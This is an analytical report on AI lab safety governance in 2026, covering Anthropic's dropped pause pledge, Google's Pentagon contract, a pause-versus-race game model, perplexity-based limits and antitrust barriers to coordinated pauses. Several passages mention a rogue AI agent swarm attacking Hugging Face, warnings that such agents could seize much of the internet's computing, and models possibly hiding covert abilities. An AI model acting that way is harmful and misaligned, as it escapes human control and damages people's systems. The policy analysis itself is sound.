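Another article in Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings from more senior insiders since 2023, and argued that this one differed in its reach and the political mood. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, since earlier critics had met with silence from their companies, while Coxon's colleagues agreed with him within hours. Hubinger's post drew 41 million views, about a quarter of Coxon's total.

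The replies surely helped Coxon's thread spread, but the subject was already in the news. OpenAI's leaders had published their own warnings only days before, and the Hugging Face attack had made runaway AI agents seem more plausible. Nobody can tell from the view counts how far the thread would have spread in a month with less AI news.

Some skeptics suspected a coordinated campaign, noting that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread and that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo answers that this is an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Planning the publicity doesn't make the message false, and companies launch products the same way. Skeptics also pointed to funding from safety advocacy fellowships. The evidence for that suspicion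 is thinner, though nobody seems to have answered it.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, agreed with Coxon and promoted a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The thread gave the bill publicity, but Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had been working on it before Coxon resigned. Newton also reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack that week, though he would have had reason to do so without Coxon.

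### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not respond at first but later told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement does not address the criticism, because a company's safeguards can be better than its rivals' and still be inadequate for how fast it is moving.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that shared Coxon's worries about self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his argument that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said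 that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Amodei also said on television that Coxon had not mainly been criticizing Anthropic. Coxon denied this, and his thread supports him. In the first post, he names both companies and says that neither acts responsibly. In the fourth, he criticizes Anthropic specifically for racing even though it understands the danger. In Amodei's favor, Coxon judged OpenAI's staff more harshly and had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic. This suggests that he thought Anthropic was the better of the two, but he still criticized it.

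paddo argues that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite, because his essay says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. This overstates the gap. Coxon also favored pacing agreements between American labs, and he raised a ban only as something that preventing a global race might require.

Coxon and Amodei disagree more deeply about who should decide. Coxon thinks a private company should not start the final stretch towards superintelligence on its own judgment. Under Amodei's proposal, as paddo describes it, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Evaluators who can only watch could report that Anthropic was going too fast, but they couldn't make it stop. The day after Coxon resigned, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had already removed a pledge to halt development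 if it failed to control the risks.

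## Safety promises withdrawn at Anthropic and Google

The pledge to halt was central to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for more than two years. In February 2025, Google gave up an older promise not to build AI for weapons. Fourteen months later, it signed a Pentagon contract that is hard to reconcile with that promise. Both companies published the rules they later changed, so anyone can compare the versions without relying on a former employee's memory.

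### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the policy used AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Each level required its own security measures and limits on use. If its models became too capable for those safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

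The company planned to test for the next level every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute (its training computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore still be below the danger level at the next, after growing only fourfold.

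If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, staff had to pause training and analyze the risk. If the model had already passed the danger level, they had to lock down its files while executives considered deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote on measuring risk in its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which case the company might loosen its rules after consulting governments.

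Anthropic used the pledge to promote its policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### How the exception grew

The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. This made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, because a careless rival was no longer a remote possibility.

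The summary at the front didn't reflect this, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was firmer than it was. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

That month Anthropic also activated its level-3 safeguards and narrowed the level-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company said the threats it had in mind at that level did not call for such protection. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders can't tell whether the change cleared up a misunderstanding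 or weakened a requirement the company was about to miss.

### What changed in February 2026

Karnofsky led the rewrite that produced version 3.0. The main differences are these.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Help for novices making known biological or chemical weapons | Level-3 protections | Level-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
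| Theft of a model by a state | Stronger security required at a later level | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Set by what would keep risk acceptable | A public roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals, none binding |
| Reporting | Test results and reports on safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly the only developer that has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up research. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument but Anthropic can't yet.

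Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all months away from a highly capable model, and that one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it isn't alone in front and its rivals aren't all careful. The commitments therefore leave out the case that worries most critics, a close race with at least one reckless competitor. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases too, but it described that revision as mostly clarification.

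The new reports and goals have some substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limit of its argument that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. One roadmap goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, which is what GovAI means by "grading its own homework".

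Anthropic has already changed some of its new promises. In February it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. An April revision, by contrast, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company and whose members have no financial stake in it. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers.

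### The threshold that Anthropic then met

The rewrite soon had a practical effect. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Anthropic defined it as the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. GovAI notes that the company had previously used this definition for the higher of its two research thresholds. Karnofsky wrote that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed this threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally.

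On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

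In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's plan at this threshold is to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and systematically assess its models' alignment. It must also get an outside review if it heavily redacts the public risk report, but it does not have to pause. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop, invoke the exception for careless rivals, or argue that it had not reached the threshold. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic revised the definition in April and July,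 and the November finding is based on a forecast. Still, less than nine months after withdrawing the pledge, the company announced that it had met the kind of threshold the pledge was meant for.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic argues that the old thresholds were too unclear to act on. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. It supported a long laboratory trial to test whether the risk is high, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic added that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest security, since the research institute RAND considers its own top standard "currently not possible".

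Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He also saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Karnofsky's explanation is the most revealing. He says that while Anthropic was preparing for the higher levels, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because the alternative could be extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. If he is right about the pressure, the pledge was discouraging honest measurement, which is a good reason to change it. His account is also evidence, from someone defending the company, that commercial pressure reached the people who assess risk at the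 lab with the best reputation for safety.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. As Karnofsky points out, the wording always allowed revision. But for two years Anthropic let its staff describe the policy as binding, so it can't fairly blame people for believing them.

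GovAI at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, but came to think it was better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. It still objected, with good reason, that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Such measures would burden Anthropic little and wouldn't give any rival the lead, so the problem of careless rivals doesn't explain why the company left them out. GovAI also argued that if only regulation can solve that problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

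Jacob Coxon reported that colleagues felt they had to go first because they trusted nobody else. The new policy supports his report, as Anthropic's written reason for dropping the pledge is similar. The policy doesn't show that Anthropic has skimped on its existing safeguards, and GovAI found that the February revision lowered none of them.

### Google's principles and the Pentagon contract

Google published its AI principles in 2018, under pressure from employees who objected to military work. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. Demis Hassabis, other senior researchers and DeepMind also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal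 autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles that no longer included this list of applications.

Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who withheld private details from his account of leaving, tried to restore some of those limits. He had earlier worked at Stuart Russell's AI safety center in Berkeley. He began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. The campaign changed direction in February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models and Turner concluded that Google would face the same demand.

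Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with two limits. Google's AI would not go into systems that select and attack targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation. Seven senior employees would review defense contracts, but they could only advise. If the leadership overruled them, this would be disclosed in a yearly report to AI staff. Abolishing the group would require advance notice and disclosure of any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make it hard to remove these limits as quietly as Google had removed the 2018 list.

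On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, neither answered until he reminded them. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but warned that a reply would take months. He pressed the senior staff again, offering to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and heard nothing. Senior managers had meanwhile been telling him that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, but he circulated a memo predicting that the leadership would sign one.

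Google signed a classified agreement in late April that, according to press reports, lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust the safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Under those terms, Google could object to a use but not stop it, and it might never learn of the use because the network is classified.

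Google says that providing commercial models under industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis had earlier told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. The increased danger is a real argument for changing the principles, but Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text contradicts him, since it ruled out the listed uses whatever their benefits.

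Bloomberg News reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. This counts in Google's favor, because someone there could evidently still reject a particular project. But reviewers need to know what the customer will do with the product, and a contract for any lawful purpose doesn't specify that.

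Public records and news reports confirm much of Turner's account, including the old and new principles, the contract terms and a petition he organized that about 250 colleagues signed. Turner is the only source for the managers' assurances and for what happened to his proposal. The policy staff may have read and rejected the proposal, or known that the lawyers were already negotiating something else. He resigned without another job and says he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he had little obvious financial reason to invent a snub.

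### Who can change a voluntary promise

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto the text. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced. Karnofsky disputes that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes, because this revision took him about a year of effort, but all of that friction was inside the company.

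Outsiders have little power to enforce the remaining commitments. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The company keeps its legal duties in separate documents, so the board can rewrite the voluntary policy without changing those duties. Google's 2018 principles were even easier to replace. Turner says the company never announced the Pentagon agreement to its staff.

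Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a contract is harder to undo than a company's own policy, because changing it takes both parties. In the same week that Anthropic withdrew the pledge to pause, it refused to remove limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance from its existing military contract. The Pentagon retaliated by designating the company a supply-chain risk, but it couldn't delete the terms by itself. A contract still depends on leaders who are willing to defend it. Anthropic's leaders accepted a serious threat to their business, while Google's agreed to terms that they were free to refuse.

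A notice period would be a modest improvement. If Anthropic had needed the Trust's consent and 90 days' notice to weaken its policy, it might still have dropped the pledge, but employees, customers and legislators would have had time to argue first. A company would need an exception for emergencies, and the history of Anthropic's own exception shows how such clauses can broaden. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and the pledges that Anthropic and Google withdrew depended on willingness.

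### Whether a promise kept alone does any good

The best defense of both companies is that if one of them kept its promise, a less careful competitor might simply take the lead. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that a rival is close behind and would behave worse, that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, and that a pause would not persuade governments or other companies to follow.

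The last assumption is the weakest. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in the current climate would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. GovAI thinks a pause would be a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. Neither can cite an example, because no frontier lab has paused for long by itself. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks and did not keep it from releasing Astra in September, so a lab can evidently withstand short pauses. But they are little evidence of whether it could withstand the years of delay that Karnofsky thinks it might take to protect a model from state-backed thieves.

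Google's refusal would probably not have kept the Pentagon from getting AI. Turner concedes that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models anyway, though he hoped that Google could form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the 2018 weapons pledge was about the signers' own conduct, so another company's willingness to supply the Pentagon did not release them from it.

Anthropic took a similar view in its 2023 footnote, declining to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. By 2026 it was judging its conduct by the risk from the whole industry. Karnofsky writes that he had come to think committing to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. He says the revision did not come from a belief that current models were highly dangerous or from a recent loss of hope in regulation.

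## Competition: why labs say they cannot slow down alone

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt partly because it thought one company would achieve little by pausing while others raced. Many current employees of frontier labs say the same about their own employers. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of them publicly endorsed part of the argument that Steven Adler and other former employees had already made.

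### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control them. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

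They want the means to slow down later, presumably including ways to check what a rival is training, but they are not asking anyone to slow down yet.

The statement appeared on 28 July. A day later it had more than 1,200 signatories, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the number has since reached 1,386. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had all left OpenAI, also signed. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

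Signing was therefore hardly an act of dissent. An engineer who signs alongside the chief scientist risks much less than one who endorses a colleague's resignation post, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how alarmed the staff are. The leaders' signatures are more informative. By signing, they accepted that competition discourages each of them from slowing down and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. They did not accept Jacob Coxon's further charge that their companies act irresponsibly.

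Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

### Two labs that can pause or race

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Whether that description is right depends on what a lab gains by racing alone. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and show what one lab gets, with higher being better.

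| This lab's choice | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the racer shares the danger | 2 | 1 |

If the other lab pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 3*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is always worth 1 more than pausing, so both labs race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both paused.

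Now suppose that a lab racing alone might lose control of what it builds and suffer along with everyone else, so racing alone is worth only 2. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is worth 3*p*, so it is better when *p* is above one half. A lab that puts *p* at 30% expects 0.9 from pausing and 1.3 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it expects 2.1 from pausing and 1.7 from racing, so it pauses.

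The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. Changing that choice would take a penalty of more than 1 for racing, probably one set by law. In the game where the racing lab shares the danger, inspections could be enough if they made each lab sufficiently confident that the other would pause.

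Inspections could help in a prisoner's dilemma too if the labs choose again every month. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the first month, but if its rival notices and resumes racing, the lab that cheated loses 2 in every month after that. This deterrent works only if a month's lead isn't decisive, and AI that builds better AI might make it decisive.

People who stress the consequences of falling behind usually have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Examples include Adler's careful lab, which faces rivals willing to cut corners, and Jared Kaplan's objection to unilateral commitments at Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that the United States can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If he is right that *p*,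 the chance of a pause, is close to zero for China, racing is the better choice in both games. His argument depends on that prediction as much as on the value of winning.

Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Gao think the danger extends to whoever wins, which fits the game with a shared danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree, since he wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer makes most sense for a company that would rather pause with its rivals than race ahead of them. A cynic could reply that Anthropic gives up nothing by making an offer that depends on a verification system nobody has built.

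The more competitors a lab has, the harder it is to count on all of them pausing. If four rivals each have an 80% chance of pausing and decide independently, the chance that all four pause is only 41%.

Labs can, however, delay work on their own for short periods. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported, and Anthropic has put off its next large pretraining run.

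### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has a motive to underestimate how willing its rivals are to cooperate. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published about three months after he quit, he grants that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he thinks those good intentions are part of the problem.

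If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. His examples of safety policies that Anthropic backed down from include its commitment to pause and its decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store what its customers send.

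Zarkesh's more original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to go on thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so its own acceleration would be harder to defend if those competitors turned out to be sincere. Individual employees have a similar incentive, since people who see themselves as altruists don't want to discover that their work did harm. The company and its employees may then see a rival's safety measure as a maneuver, whatever the rival's intent.

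In the example with a shared danger, such a mistake could start a race that neither lab wants. Suppose OpenAI is 70% likely to pause, but Anthropic believes the figure is 30% and so races. OpenAI sees this, lowers its estimate of how likely Anthropic is to pause, and races too.

Zarkesh found it contemptuous that Amodei's most recent essay on pacing gave a single sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He added that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

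As an infrastructure manager, Zarkesh was well placed to hear how colleagues talked about OpenAI, and Coxon separately described "excessive paranoia" about the company. But Zarkesh is also making a claim about motives, which is unlikely to be settled by documents. The distrust may be partly deserved, and Zarkesh accepts that it has a history. In 2017, OpenAI policy adviser Page Hedley proposed that the company avert an arms race by building a coalition of labs. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei had hired Hedley, so Amodei has reason to be wary now that Brockman is calling for limits.

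He also finds Anthropic's net effect on the world hard to defend. He says it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to distill (use to train their own). Whether it did so depends on how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic, which he does not estimate.

### The influence a leader gains

The best answer to Zarkesh is that a careful company at the front can change how the others behave. Amodei called this "Race to the Top" in his November 2026 essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

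Amodei admits that although leading gives a company more influence, it also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. His disagreement with Zarkesh depends mainly on how much less. If a company in third place had most of the influence of one in first, Anthropic could protect most of what it values without leading.

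Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors two months after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause. METR had introduced the idea of safety frameworks, a White House accord had encouraged steps like embedded evaluators, and the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI its own reasons to admit assessors.

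Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, and with making real sacrifices such as moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. But according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he objects that setting an example has limited reach among labs that don't trust or talk to one another.

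### What the companies propose

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet's computing, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its practices as well as its finished models.
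- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Only the first step was something Anthropic could do alone, and it committed to that immediately.

Amodei argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but people could have started work in 2023 on the inspection methods and international agreements that the labs now say are missing, because that work didn't depend on stronger models.

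In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic also voluntarily delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

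Altman and Brockman published their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. They look at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, and argue that commercial competition is useful because it gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating. They want limits on superintelligence that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

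Constantin pointed out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only when people can demonstrably monitor the models could be strict. But without a specific limit and someone to judge compliance, the proposal doesn't yet restrain anyone.

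### Perplexity as a measure

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had set out the idea eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Testers record the probability the model gave to each word that came next, take the geometric mean, and divide 1 by it. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/9, the geometric mean is 1/6 and the perplexity is 6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

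Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models even though the scores show competitors where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. These figures, which are based on OpenAI's own data, support the critics' sense of urgency. However, the models were tested on text from OpenAI's codebase, so the figures describe how well they predict that kind of text in particular.

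Zarkesh called the disclosure a "true olive branch". He also predicted that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any pacing mechanism and would struggle to separate those arguments from its commercial interests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate, and listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

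Kaplan's central objection is well founded because loss measures only pretraining, and labs then improve their models through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

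People outside Anthropic have reached similar conclusions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, they improved about half as fast as the best such models overall (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the same held for the big labs' closed models, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed.

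Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that such a limit would be good but that other ways of pacing would be better. They write for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. One of their worries is that a lab could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would score terribly on ordinary text but be just as dangerous.

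Pachocki had already conceded the gap over reinforcement learning, and he proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan's criticism is therefore poor evidence of the bias that Zarkesh predicted, and the exchange of data is mild evidence against it. Negotiations between the labs over a limit that would end Anthropic's lead would be a harder test for that bias.

### Whether the labs may lawfully agree

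Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many such agreements, but they normally condemn price-fixing and output limits among competitors without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like an output limit, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

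Citing safety might not protect a company from antitrust liability. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might view catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company's lawyers have to consider that it could face years of litigation and triple damages.

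The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead analyzes a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause at every lab building something similar. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact but still works much like one. A formal pact among the labs is the riskiest, and the promises, inspections and penalties that would make it credible to its members would also prove in court that it existed.

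The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. By Felstead's analysis, the plaintiffs would need to show an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public isn't one. The plaintiffs might point to the July statement, which people from several labs signed and OpenAI helped to word. But the signatories were asking the government to act, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together.

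Even a weak antitrust suit could discourage the labs from talking to each other, which would make their complaint about competition more credible. But that risk doesn't fully excuse them. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted, and Felstead's analysis gives no reason a lab could not slow down on its own. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying the law. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki has said he favors both binding rules for all the companies and voluntary slowing.

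### The charge that the warnings are a corporate plot

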